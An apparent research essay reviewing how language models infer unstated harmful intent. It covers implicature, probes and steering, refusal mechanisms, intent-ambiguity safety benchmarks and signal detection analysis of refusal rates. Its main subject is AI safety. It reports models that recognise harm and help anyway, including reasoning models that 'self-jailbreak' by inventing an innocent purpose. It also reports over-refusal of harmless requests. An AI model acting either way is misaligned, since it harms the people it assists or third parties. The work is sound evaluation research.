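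Separate runs that limited the number of thinking tokens showed the same pattern. Compared with no thinking, Qwen3-8B gave the implied reading of "some" 37.2 percentage points more often with 128 tokens and 21.8 points less often with 1,024, so short and long thinking can have opposite effects on the same model.

One published trace shows what the model may be doing as it reasons. The model is asked whether "Some elephants are mammals" is a good way to describe the facts. It reasons that all elephants are mammals, but that "some" is still true because it means at least one. It is still going back and forth over whether that makes the sentence a good description when the researchers cut the trace, and it answers "yes". In earlier studies, most adults rejected such sentences.

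A forced answer does not show what the model had concluded by that point, since the interruption may affect the answer. The cause of the shift is also unclear. Kou and colleagues had predicted that a word such as "technically" would come just before the shift, but this happened in only about a fifth of the traces that shifted.

The literal reading is sometimes better. Whether "some" suggests "not all" depends on whether the speaker has checked every case. Kou and colleagues varied this across scenarios, and most models' answers changed little. The exception was gpt-oss-120b, which at low effort gave the implied reading 84.0 points more often when the speaker had checked every case than when the speaker had not. At high effort the gap was 62.5 points. Although it comes from only one model, this is clearer evidence than the headline results that longer reasoning can harm interpretation, because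 the context determined the right reading and more reasoning made the model less responsive to that context.

Training can make a model more literal even when the model does not reason before answering. The base version of OLMo-3 gave the implied reading of "some" 75.6% of the time, and further training on examples of written reasoning reduced this to 39.7%. In Tülu-3, preference optimisation reduced it from 46.2% to 14.1%. In the study by Yu and colleagues, preference optimisation improved models' written explanations more consistently than any other training stage. Preference optimisation, which helps models explain what a speaker means, may therefore also weaken one of the most common implicatures, although the two studies mostly used different models.

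### Meaning that depends on context

By contrast, thinking raised scores on most tests in which the meaning depended on context. Qwen3-8B gained 10.7 points on figurative language, from 78.5% to 89.3%, and 17.5 points on Circa, a collection of indirect answers. In one Circa exchange, a person who is thinking of changing jobs is asked about wanting a new challenge and mentions being bored at work. Kou and colleagues tested 14 models on Circa, and none got significantly worse with thinking. The gains ranged from 32.8 points for Skywork-OR1-7B to 1.2 for SmolLM3-3B, and the smallest could be chance.

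Other results were weaker. On a sample of 95 items from Ruis and colleagues' test, Qwen3-8B gained 6.5 points, which could be due to chance. Kou and colleagues also reran the telephone calls from Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues' cancellation test. Qwen3-8B recognised 38.7% of the implicatures with natural thinking and 36.0% without it. Its score for revising an implicature after the speaker had cancelled it rose more, from 76.0% to 85.3%.

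Recognition on that test's "some" items fell from 100% to 65.2%, while success with cancellations rose from 46.4% to 94.2%. Checking what the words strictly entail could explain both changes. It would make a model less likely to read "some" as "not all", and more likely to detect that "I think they all do that now" contradicts "not all".

Detecting unstated harm is more like interpreting the bored employee example than interpreting "some", because a reader of the house message has to connect the aunt's signing habits with the question about wording. Written reasoning gives a model an opportunity to make that connection.

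But a clue to harm can also depend on a single word. If the user had written "My aunt understands some of what she signs", the worrying part would be "some", which implies that she doesn't understand all of it. A model that reasoned for longer might disregard that implication.

Longer reasoning may help models detect unstated harm, but this is only an inference until someone tests it on harmful requests. These tests, like the earlier ones, use harmless exchanges and prompts that tell the model to interpret them. Without such a prompt, a model might spend its whole trace on property law when the user with the aunt asks for legal wording. A proper test would give the same model harmful and harmless versions of a request, with reasoning off and on, and record both the purpose it inferred and whether it refused.

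### Reasoning about what other people believe

Spotting a concealed purpose may also require a model to consider what the user wants it to believe. Psychologists call the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others theory of mind. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on three tests of this ability. The reasoning models did better in every comparison on one test, worse in every comparison on another, and worse in most comparisons on the third, HiToM. The HiToM stories include deceptive characters, and the hardest questions involve four layers of belief, such as what Ann thinks Ben thinks Carl thinks Dee believes. OpenAI's o3 scored 83.8% on HiToM at its lowest reasoning effort and 69.3% at its highest.

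Gong and colleagues conclude that long deliberation makes models worse at complex social questions, but a limit on output length could be a simpler explanation. Where they could, they limited each model's output to 2,048 tokens. DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers on HiToM clustered at 8,000 to 10,000 characters, which is roughly 2,000 tokens of English. If the limit covered the reasoning as well as the answer, the model may have made many of these errors because it ran out of tokens.

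Another result from Gong and colleagues fits this explanation. When they stopped Qwen3-8B's thinking after 1,500 tokens and made it answer, its score on HiToM rose from 48.1% to 70.6%. That could mean that less thinking is better, or just that the model now always reached an answer. The model scored only 55.8% with thinking off, so a moderate amount of reasoning did help.

de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026), in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks*, reach a more favourable conclusion. They wrote 14 variations on classic tests, designed to catch models that rely on a familiar pattern. In one, Jake puts toys in a box, closes it and labels it "nike shoes". With thinking off, Claude answered that Jake believes the box contains shoes, and corrected itself only when the researchers asked why. Its average score over the 14 items was 50% with thinking off and 71% with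 thinking on. Both versions failed the same four items. De Haan and colleagues therefore suggest that reasoning makes a model more reliable at finding answers it could already reach, and does not give it a new ability. With so few items, this is a tentative conclusion.

Their traces also show how reasoning can lead a model away from the right interpretation. In one story, a boy cleaning the kitchen spills flour everywhere, and his father walks in and says, "Wow, everything is so clean now!" Claude and Grok-3-mini both considered sarcasm, then decided that the father had not yet seen the mess. A model could dismiss a well-founded suspicion about the aunt in the same way, because there is nearly always an innocent explanation.

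### Training on explanations of implicatures

What a model reasons about may matter as much as how long it reasons. When Kou and colleagues began each reasoning trace with a sentence about what the speaker intends to convey, Qwen3.5-9B gave the implied reading of "some" 44.9% of the time, up from 1.3%. A sentence about careful reasoning raised the rate only to 11.5%. The effect was smaller in Qwen3-32B, where the sentence about intention reversed less than a third of the drop in implied readings that thinking had caused.

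*Understand the Implication* describes a 2025 attempt to train models in this kind of reasoning. The researchers took questions with indirect answers and had GPT-4o-mini explain why each answer meant "yes" or "no". Preference optimisation also needs wrong explanations for comparison, so a linguist wrote templates for them. The researchers then trained three small models, either on the correct labels alone or on explanations followed by labels. The table shows the models' average F1 scores on new items. F1 is measured out of 100 and penalises both missed and mistaken answers.

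| Model | Training method | Labels only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | examples | 44.8 | 82.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | preference optimisation | 67.9 | 81.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | examples | 71.4 | 78.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | preference optimisation | 80.8 | 82.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | examples | 82.2 | 93.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | preference optimisation | 88.5 | 84.2 |

The paper reports that the explanations raised scores by an average of 11.12 points. More than half of the total gain comes from the first row, where training on labels alone had left Llama worse than before any training (56.5). The other five rows average a gain of about 6 points, and one of them is a loss. Still, Gemma's best score matched that of an untrained 70-billion-parameter Llama model.

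The researchers also tested Gemma on tasks outside its training and report an average gain of 16.10 points over training on labels. The gains for the two training methods averaged only 1.1 and 4.9 points on two collections of figurative language and one on implicature and presupposition. They averaged 22.8 and 35.7 points on a group made up of presupposition, reference (what an expression such as "that one" picks out) and Ruis and colleagues' test. This larger gain is partly because training on labels made Gemma worse. It lowered the model's score on reference from 15.8 to 4.3, while training on examples with explanations raised it to 69.3. The training data also included the questions from Ruis and colleagues' test with different answers, so that test wasn't entirely new to the model.

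These models were very small, and the method seems to help less with larger models that already reason. *PragReST* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the method to Qwen3-8B. The model's score rose from 80.3% to 82.8% on Ruis and colleagues' test but fell from 73.4% to 69.8% on Hu and colleagues' questions. Both changes are small enough to be due to chance.

Park and colleagues' own method teaches a model to compare what a speaker said with what they would probably have said if they had meant something else. The house message calls for this comparison, since a worried nephew would more likely have asked how to protect his aunt. The training has three steps:

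1. The model writes practice questions about implied meaning and discards the weaker half.
2. It answers them with an instruction to consider what else the speaker could have said. The researchers then remove the instruction and train the model on the answers it judged correct, including the reasoning.
3. It practises on the questions again, and further training rewards the answers that it judges correct.

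Across three tests, training with a comparison of alternatives raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by an average of 5.4 points and Qwen3-14B's by 5.5. Much of the gain came from practising interpretation, with or without that comparison. On Ruis and colleagues' test, Qwen3-14B scored 82.7% before training, 84.3% after the same training with a general instruction to reason about meaning, and 86.5% with the comparison of alternatives.

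Kou and colleagues later ran the trained 8-billion-parameter model on their own items. With natural thinking, it gave the implied reading of "some" 19.2% of the time, while the original Qwen3-8B never did. For "or", the trained model gave the implied reading 21.2% of the time and the original 1.0%. The trained model's rates were still below the original model's rates with thinking switched off, which were 29.5% for "some" and 37.4% for "or".

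## Intentions that models represent but do not act on

The tests so far judge a model's interpretation by its replies. But a model might infer what a speaker wants and still write a reply that doesn't reflect it. Researchers can look for this in open models by examining the numbers these models compute as they read a message.

### Probes and steering

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. A linear probe is a classifier that researchers train on these numbers. It multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and sorts messages into two classes according to whether the total is above a threshold. If the probe also works on new messages, the activations contain information about the difference between the classes, and researchers say the model represents that difference.

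The weights also define a direction in the space of possible activations, because moving the activations that way raises the probe's total. In steering, researchers add a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model writes, and see whether its replies change:

> steered activations = original activations + α × direction

The number α sets the strength of the push.

A successful probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe reads. According to *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026), a feature must be readable from the activations to influence behaviour, but being readable is not sufficient. The probe may also have learned something other than what the researchers intended. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a study of probes for malicious prompts, researchers removed the malicious meaning from prompts but kept their structure,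 and the activations still clustered with those of the originals. A probe for fraud could likewise detect any message about relatives and paperwork.

Steering can show that changing a model's activations changes its behaviour. Since a large change in almost any direction can disrupt a model, researchers also need to test changes of the same size in random directions. Even if those don't have the same effect, the model may normally produce the behaviour through a different mechanism.

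### Wanting recognition and getting feedback

Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, used both methods on a harmless difference in what people want. For example, two messages end by presenting a birdhouse in identical words. In one, the sender first says that they rarely share what they make but are proud of this one, which suggests that they want recognition. In the other, the sender first asks for blunt criticism. Kwon wrote 120 such messages about 60 objects, using eight phrasings of each wish.

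The probe used the activations just before the model would start its reply. Kwon trained it on seven phrasings of each wish and tested it on the eighth. At the best layer, it reached 100% accuracy in all six models, which came from four families. A classifier based only on which words each message contained did no better than chance. The probe also scored 99% on the base versions of two of the models. This fits Yu and colleagues' finding that base models already have a fair amount of pragmatic ability.

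In a harder version, the sender never says what they want and mentions only that the object is a birthday present for their mother, or that it is going in their portfolio. The probes identified the implied wish 87% to 95% of the time, compared with 65% for the classifier that saw only words. Some of that accuracy may come from the warm tone of the birthday messages, since probes trained on warm messages scored only 63% to 83% on neutral ones. Still, this result is the closest to the house message, because the model has to infer the wish.

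The replies to people who wanted recognition were less impressive. The table shows how often each model replied without offering feedback.

| Model | Default | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 60% | 95% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 82% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | 88% | 92% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 93% | 96% |

The first three models often failed to act on a wish that they represented, and steering largely corrected this. The other three already respected the wish most of the time. Telling Qwen2.5-3B explicitly what the sender wanted worked about as well as steering (93%). A vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for made the model do worse (45%).

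Steering also suppressed feedback that people had asked for. In the two smaller Qwen models, it cut unwanted feedback from 35–40% of replies to 2–5%, and requested feedback from 77–80% to 7–12%. The difference between the two rates fell from about 40 points to 10 at most. In Llama, requested feedback fell from 68% to 42%, and the difference stayed at about 25 points. Steering therefore made the models less likely to offer feedback, but no better at telling who wanted it. The same effect on refusals would be a change in the response criterion, not in discriminability.

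Kwon argues that the direction does more than suppress feedback, because it is nearly at right angles to a direction that tracks feedback. This shows the two directions differ, but a sender who asked for criticism and got congratulations still did not receive the criticism.

The comparison with random directions was also close. On a set of 24 messages, steering towards criticism produced 14 more replies with feedback than steering towards recognition in one model, and 16 more in another. Steering along 48 random directions produced differences of at most 13 and 15, respectively.

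Kwon's main causal tests concern this harmless contrast. A smaller experiment steered two models between letting someone vent and solving their problem, and produced a clear gain in one of them. For a third contrast, between wanting support and wanting help, some random directions had a larger effect than the learned one. In all three contrasts, the right response is to give the sender what they want. If a model acted the same way on the intentions of someone cheating their aunt, it would draft a document designed to deceive her.

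### Separating detection from generation

In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied harmful requests by removing parts of models, much as neuroscientists learn from brain injuries. They estimated how much each parameter contributed to harmful answers, excluded the parameters that ordinary tasks also needed, and set the highest-scoring of the rest to zero. This removed at most one parameter in 100,000.

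The researchers then tested what the altered models could still do. These models refused so readily that they often would not even say whether a request was harmful, so the researchers took steps to prevent refusals when measuring the abilities in this table.

| | Llama-3.1-8B before | Llama-3.1-8B after | Qwen2.5-14B before | Qwen2.5-14B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers (0 to 1) | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
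| Harmful requests called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Harmless requests called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |
| Quality of explanations of harm (1 to 5) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

The models almost stopped producing harmful answers, but they could still recognise harmful requests and, somewhat less well, explain the harm. Removing random parameters of similar size had almost no effect. The method could not remove factual knowledge without damaging other abilities, so it would not find this separation for every ability.

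Detection became less accurate, though. Llama called nearly a third of harmless requests harmful, and it refused 70% of harmless questions about financial advice, up from 2%. A user with an innocent question about an aunt's house might well be refused.

There is weaker evidence that models can refuse harmful requests without recognizing the harm. Orgad and colleagues could not remove detection from Llama without making the whole model incoherent. They removed it from Qwen, which then answered "no" whenever it was asked if a request was harmful, but still refused 81% of the harmful ones. Because it gave the same answer for every request, Qwen may have lost only the ability to answer "yes". Refusal and detection were also partly linked. When the researchers removed parameters that support refusal, Qwen called only 63% of harmful requests harmful.

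These requests were all openly harmful, so a model could recognise them from their wording. The experiments show that a model can lose the ability to produce harm and still detect it. They do not show how often an intact model detects harm and helps anyway, or whether the two abilities also separate when the model has to infer a request's purpose.

Other work suggests that refusal may use only part of what a model represents about a request. *HARC* (2026) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal in five model families. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) swapped parts of the activations between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B. Swapping more of the activations associated with moral content had a larger effect on the model's moral judgements, but the effect on refusals stayed at about the level that a single harm signal produced.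 Such a model could represent the user as deceiving the aunt and still not refuse, if the deception left that signal unchanged. But refusals in a Llama model responded to broader moral content, so the finding may not apply to most models.

### Recognising harm and helping anyway

Intact models sometimes help with requests that they can identify as harmful. *Unpredictable Safety* (2026) measured how often models clearly identified a harm in a scenario but also gave guidance on causing it. The rate was 4% for trafficking, 39% for labour abuses and 79% for surveillance. The models recognised the harm in these cases, but they may have judged surveillance acceptable more often, which would be poor judgement rather than a failure to act on a judgement.

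*GrandGuard* (2026) is closer to the house message because it concerns older people. When asked, most of the models it tested labelled at least 60% of the prompts unsafe for older adults, while the share of safe responses ranged from 22.6% to 89.8%. The paper measures the gap by subtracting one rate from the other, so it does not show that a model gave unsafe responses to the same prompts it had labelled unsafe. The Claude Sonnet models gave safe responses more often than they labelled prompts unsafe.

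*Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that a probe separated dangerous medical cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%, while the model's answers flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points, but the two numbers measure different things, because the probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random dangerous case above a random harmless one. A model could rank cases just as well and still flag fewer than half of the dangerous ones if it required strong evidence before giving a warning. The paper also found that mechanistic methods could not correct the model's errors, so Kwon's success with steering may not carry over to more serious mistakes.

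A model's recognition of harm can also weaken while it reasons. In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2025) tested models trained to reason about subjects such as mathematics and code. When asked whether openly harmful requests were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe, but they gave harmful answers to 60% to 95% of the same requests. In many of these cases, the model had invented an innocent purpose for the request in its written reasoning. Asked for a plan to steal customers' card details, one model assumed that the user was a security professional testing a shop's defences, although nothing in the request suggested this.

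Yong and Bach then found that, in one of these models, sentences like the one about the security professional moved the activations away from a direction associated with perceived harm. Steering them back could restore the refusal. So by the time it answered, the model represented the request as less harmful than it had at the start. The failure is partly that the model loses a correct interpretation, so how it classifies a request when asked is a poor guide to how it represents that request when answering it.

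*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) reports a more sudden change in poorly aligned reasoning models. A probe predicted refusal throughout the models' reasoning, but its score dropped sharply just before the answer. The researchers interpret the high scores as recognition of harm. But they trained the probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from answers to ordinary ones, so it could not distinguish recognising harm from being ready to refuse.

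Models also miss risks. *AURA-Eval* (2026) tested models acting as agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. The models most often acted unsafely by overlooking the risk in their reasoning and then doing as asked. But even when Llama-3.1-8B's reasoning had identified the risk, about half of its actions were unsafe.

### Telling misunderstanding from failure to act

A model that gives a harmful answer may have missed the user's purpose, or it may have inferred the purpose without this affecting its reply. Better training in implicature would help with the first problem but might do nothing for the second.

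An experiment could tell these apart by adapting Kwon's matched messages. Every message would end with "What wording makes a house transfer binding?" and only the sentence before it would change:

- "My aunt signs whatever I put in front of her."
- "My aunt signs whatever her carer puts in front of her."
- "My aunt reads every line before she signs."

The second version matters most as a control. It mentions the same weakness but suggests a user who is worried about somebody else, so a probe that responded only to mentions of vulnerable relatives would treat it like the first. The researchers would need messages with many different relatives, possessions and phrasings, and should keep some of these out of the probe's training. They could train the probe on messages that state the user's purpose and test it on messages that don't.

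Researchers should give the model each message in three separate conversations. In the first, the model would reply while the researchers recorded its activations. In the second, the user would state the plan openly. In the third, the researchers would ask the model how likely various purposes were. They should not ask this in the first conversation, because the question would prompt the model to look for a hidden purpose.

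| What happens when the model gives a harmful answer | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The probe finds no sign of the purpose, and the model does not suggest it when asked | It missed the purpose |
| The probe finds no sign of the purpose, but the model suggests it when asked | It can infer the purpose but did not do so unprompted |
| The probe finds the purpose, and the model refuses when the user states it | It represented the purpose but did not act on it |
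| The model helps even when the user states the purpose | Its judgement or response is at fault, whatever it inferred |

A probe can miss information that the model holds in a more complicated form, so the first two explanations would be less certain than the others. To test the third, the researchers could swap activations between the versions about the user and the carer. If the reply changed to suit the other version, that would show the information can affect the response. They could also try steering, but would have to check that the model refused more exploiters without refusing more worried relatives.

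A model might also put the risk at 9%, as in the invented figures for the house message, and decide to answer. It would then have neither misunderstood the user nor failed to act on what it inferred. The researchers would therefore need to compare its estimate with those of careful readers and ask whether helping was reasonable at that level of risk.

Outside researchers can do all of this only with open models, because the companies with the strongest models do not give them access to the activations. They could still compare the three conversations using those companies' models. This would show whether a model can infer the purpose when asked and whether it refuses when the user states the purpose, but not whether it had inferred the purpose when it simply answered.

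## Safety tests on requests that leave their purpose unstated

Most safety tests can't show whether a model infers a harmful purpose, because their harmful requests name the harm. Golchin and Wetter found in *Intent Laundering* (2026) that these overt cues inflate models' scores on some widely used tests. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models refuse harm more reliably when a request states it than when they have to infer it. Chen, Zi and colleagues found in *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid* (2026) that models that refuse explicit harm can still produce stereotypes when a message only implies the harm.

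A test of unstated harm needs harmful and harmless requests that look alike. If the harmful request were a message about an aunt's house and the harmless one a question about baking bread, a model could pass by refusing anything about relatives and property. A better test would put the same message about the house into two conversations. In one, the user has just asked how to stop a neighbour from pressing the aunt to sign away her home. In the other, the user has just asked whether anyone would write to the aunt after a transfer. Neither user states a purpose, but most readers would trust the first more than the second.

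Researchers also need people to read both versions, since otherwise the label "harmful" reflects only what the test's writer had in mind. The readers should judge what the user probably wants separately from how a chatbot ought to respond, because two people can agree that there is a one in ten chance of fraud and still disagree about whether to answer.

### Benchmarks that vary the context

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) came close to this design. It gave each harmful-looking query a formal description of its context, based on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy in which whether it is acceptable to share information depends on who shares it with whom and under what norms. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench* page, the test has 450 queries, each with one safe and one unsafe context, and about 21 people judged each of the 900 combinations. Sun and colleagues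 chose this number of judges to detect real differences between contexts, and found that context had a large effect on people's judgements.

Seven models, all from 2024 or earlier, judged the same items. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the human majority on 89% of them, and GPT-4o agreed on 78%, the lowest share of the seven. Sun and colleagues found that commercial models disagreed with people particularly in safe contexts. If the human majority called half of the items safe, and GPT-4o disagreed only on those, it would have called about 44% of those safe items unsafe.

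CASE-Bench is limited as a test of whether models detect unstated harm because its descriptions supply the context a model would otherwise have to infer. The models also had to judge safety directly, which is easier than noticing a problem while answering a user. *Let Them Down Easy!* has the same limitation as CASE-Bench because it states the motive behind each question. Its human check was strict, though. Six people judged the motives, and the researchers kept only the 45 questions on which at least five agreed with the intended label.

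Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, put the purpose into the request itself. They built 115 sets, each with a benign, an ambiguous and a malicious version of one task, plus four paraphrases of the ambiguous version. GPT-5.4 wrote the requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 filtered them. Four students checked the sets and almost always agreed that the versions had the intended purposes. One of the seven areas of harm is fraud, which includes tricking people into giving up money or signatures, so the house message would fit there.

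The researchers called a set safe only if a model gave safe replies to all three versions. Models with the same average safety can therefore differ on this measure. For example, two models might each give 30 unsafe replies to the 300 requests in 100 sets. If one model's unsafe replies all fall in 10 sets, 90% of its sets are safe, but if the other's are spread across 30 sets, only 70% are. GPT-5.4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B had similar average safety, but GPT-5.4 was safe on more sets.

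A model that refused everything would be safe on every set, so Uppaal and colleagues also scored usefulness, counting an unsafe reply as zero. GPT-5.4 scored highest of the 20 models, with 0.56 out of 1, and the average was 0.42. Malicious requests lower these figures because a model can often offer little useful help in response. On the ambiguous requests alone, GPT-5.4 scored 0.63 and the average was 0.48.

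Small changes in wording often changed whether a reply was safe. Across five phrasings of an ambiguous request, models replied safely to all five in 53% of cases, unsafely to all five in 21%, and inconsistently in 25%. Some of that inconsistency may be chance, because many of the models ran at settings that let their replies vary even when the wording stays the same. Models were less consistently safe when the user wanted help with a problem or an explanation, as in the question about the aunt's house, than when the user wanted a plan or a procedure.

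Uppaal and colleagues then took the ambiguous requests that each model had answered unsafely and asked the model, in a fresh conversation, whether it should answer fully, give a limited answer or refuse. Some models often chose the full answer, which suggests they had missed the risk. GPT-5.4 more often chose a limited answer or a refusal, even though it had answered the same requests unsafely. Studies of models' internal states found a similar gap between recognising harm and acting on it, but here the question itself may have alerted GPT-5.4 to the risk. The model may also have tried to give a limited answer the first time and misjudged which details were dangerous.

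### Clarifications from honest users

In the tests above, each request stands alone. Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, studied what happens when an honest user explains why they are asking. They took 398 harmful-looking queries, drew an innocent purpose for each from the safe contexts in CASE-Bench, and listed the information a person with that purpose would need. In one example, a user asks how to impersonate a public figure on social media, then says it is for a marketing course.

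The table shows the percentage of the needed information that each model provided. The last two columns rate the harmfulness of each model's worst reply from 1 to 5, where 4 or more counts as harmful.

| Model | Query alone | Purpose stated at once | Purpose explained later | User objects or rephrases only | Harm, query alone | Harm, purpose explained later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 31 | 63 | 65 | 43 | 1.4 | 2.7 |
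| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 46 | 50 | 29 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 52 | 57 | 31 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 31 | 71 | 75 | 50 | 1.5 | 3.9 |

The models could clearly provide more information than they gave in their first replies. Longer conversations give a model more chances to cover the list, but that can't explain the whole gain, because users who kept talking without explaining themselves got much less. Harm scores also rose, partly because they reflect the worst of several replies. They rose by a smaller amount when users explained nothing.

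Every explanation in this test is true, because Zheng and colleagues took care that the purposes really were innocent. This worries me, since a model that believed every user would do very well. A complete test would also include users who give some of the same explanations but whose earlier messages contradict them.

| Test | Matched material | Where the purpose appears | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
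| CASE-Bench | 450 queries, two contexts each | In a description of the context | About 21 people per item |
| *Let Them Down Easy!* | 45 questions, two motives each | In a stated motive | Six people checked the motives |
| *OpenSafeIntent* | 115 tasks, three versions each | In the request, or left open | Four people checked the sets |
| *Useless but Safe?* | 398 queries, with and without explanation | In the user's explanation | Purposes based on CASE-Bench's contexts |

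In all four tests, either someone states the purpose, harmful or innocent, or the request fits both kinds equally well. The tests therefore measure how a model responds to a purpose more than whether it can infer one from a clue like the aunt's signing habits.

Context can also change how dangerous an answer is without changing what the user wants. *Is Safety Standard Same for Everyone?* (2025) defines a class of replies that are safe for most people but risky for a particular group. In two case studies from *Safe for Whom?* (2025), advice scored 5 out of 7 for safety when rated without information about the user's circumstances, but only 2 or 3 when rated with it. According to *Between Help and Harm* (2025), models struggle with messages from people in crisis who ask for information without mentioning the danger they are in. A refusal would not give these people the support they need. A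 test that records only whether a reply was "unsafe" cannot show whether the model misread the user's purpose or misjudged their vulnerability.

### Why the graders matter

Another model usually grades the replies in these tests, because people are slow and expensive. In *OpenSafeIntent*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 helped build the test, graded the replies and was one of the models tested. Its harm scores agreed well with people's on the benign and malicious requests. On the ambiguous requests, its scores differed from the human average by 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 3, while one person typically differed from the others by 0.56. The difference was mostly in one direction, apparently towards leniency, so the share of unsafe replies may be higher than reported.

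Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 models to judge whether requests were safe. Explaining unfamiliar slang or recent events to the models raised their average F1 score by 0.06 on a set of 194 requests written around such terms. But the models seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the safety rules contradicted what they had learned in training. When told that a policy forbids something they normally accept, they tended to keep accepting it.

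In an ordinary safety test, it may not matter much if a grader fails to change its first verdict when the context changes. But a test of context depends on cases where the same words deserve different verdicts, and such a grader will mark a model down for correctly treating those cases differently. I would trust human labels on a few hundred matched pairs over automatic labels on many thousands.

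### Separating discriminability from readiness to refuse

Suppose a company changes its chatbot and the new version refuses 97% of harmful requests, up from 90%. It may have become better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, or it may just be refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, separates the two with a pair of formulas:

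> d' = z(H) − z(FA)
>
> c = −½ [z(H) + z(FA)]

H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, and FA ("false alarms") is the share of harmless requests it refuses. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes about 1.28 and 10% becomes about −1.28.

In this theory, each request gives the model some amount of evidence of harm. The amounts for harmful and harmless requests form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, with a higher average for harmful requests. The model refuses whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Discriminability, d', is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. The response criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between those centres. A lower c means the model refuses on weaker evidence.

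| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90% | 10% | 2.56 | 0 |
| Readier to refuse | 97% | 25% | 2.56 | −0.60 |
| Better at telling them apart | 97% | 10% | 3.16 | −0.30 |

In the second row, the company has only moved the threshold. The model catches seven more of every hundred harmful requests, but it also refuses about 15 more of every hundred harmless ones. If harmless requests outnumber harmful ones by ten to one, as in the invented figures for the house message, the model refuses roughly 21 more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it catches. In the third row, the model catches as many harmful requests as in the second with no extra refusals of harmless ones, but the company would need a model that is better at telling the two apart.

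The matched tests suit signal detection analysis. Researchers can take the hit rate (H) from the versions with a harmful context and the false alarm rate (FA) from the harmless versions, so a difference in topic or vocabulary can't produce a high sensitivity score (d'). A single agreement score, like those for CASE-Bench, combines the two rates. When exploiters and honest users send identical messages in identical contexts, H equals FA and d' is zero.

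### What system prompts change

Developers often try to make a model safer with a system prompt, standing instructions that the model receives before the user's message. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested 13 models with 72 system prompts from eight families. Each family had a different priority, such as answering directly, refusing unsafe requests, asking for clarification or offering safe help. Within each family, some prompts were vague ("Be safety-first when responding"), some gave explicit conditions, and some added what to do when in doubt.

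The prompts mainly changed the criterion, which averaged 0.55 under prompts that favoured answering and 0.30 under prompts that favoured refusing. All 13 models had a lower criterion under the prompts that favoured refusing. For a model with a d' of 2.4, about the study's average, the average shift would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and of harmless requests from 4% to 7%.

More detailed instructions also made models readier to refuse. The criterion fell from 0.51 with vague prompts to 0.44 with explicit ones and 0.36 with those that covered doubtful cases. Over the same three levels, d' did not change reliably (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41). The choice of family did affect d', but less strongly and less consistently. Prompts that favoured answering gave 2.46, compared with 2.28 for those that favoured clarification. Models differed far more, with d' ranging from about 1 to 4.

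The rankings at the top deserve little weight. Ten open models answered 850 requests under each prompt, but the three frontier models answered only 28 to 30 because of the cost. On these, Gemini 3.1 Pro had a d' of 4.08, GPT-6 Astra 3.14 and Claude Opus 5.5 2.88. Only eight of the 28 requests that all 13 models shared were harmful, so reversing a model's decision on one of them moves H by 12.5 percentage points. Repeating the requests under dozens of prompts adds many replies without adding requests. The finding about the criterion is better supported, since it also held for the ten open models alone and for all 13 on the shared 28.

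The definition of a refusal also complicates the results. A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, sorted the replies into six types without seeing the requests. Its instructions classed a reply that declined and asked a question as a clarification, and one that declined and suggested a concrete alternative as safe help, so neither counted as a refusal. A model could therefore respond sensibly to a harmful request and be recorded as having missed it, which would raise c and lower d'. This may partly explain why the clarification prompts did slightly worse. One person checked 105 of the frontier models' replies and agreed with Llama's labels on 72. Most of the disagreements involved safe help.

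The requests weren't designed to test unstated harm either. The harmful ones came largely from HarmBench, where the harmful purpose is mostly stated openly, and the harmless ones from XSTest, which contains innocent requests that sound alarming, such as how to "kill" a computer program. A model can have a high d' on these by reading the words carefully, but its d' on matched versions of the house message might be much lower. I still expect a system prompt about suspicious requests to mainly change the criterion there, because an instruction to be careful adds no information about who the user is. An instruction that described how people defraud their relatives might do better, but Gupta and Tanwisuth did not test anything so specific.

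### What developers ask of models when intent is uncertain

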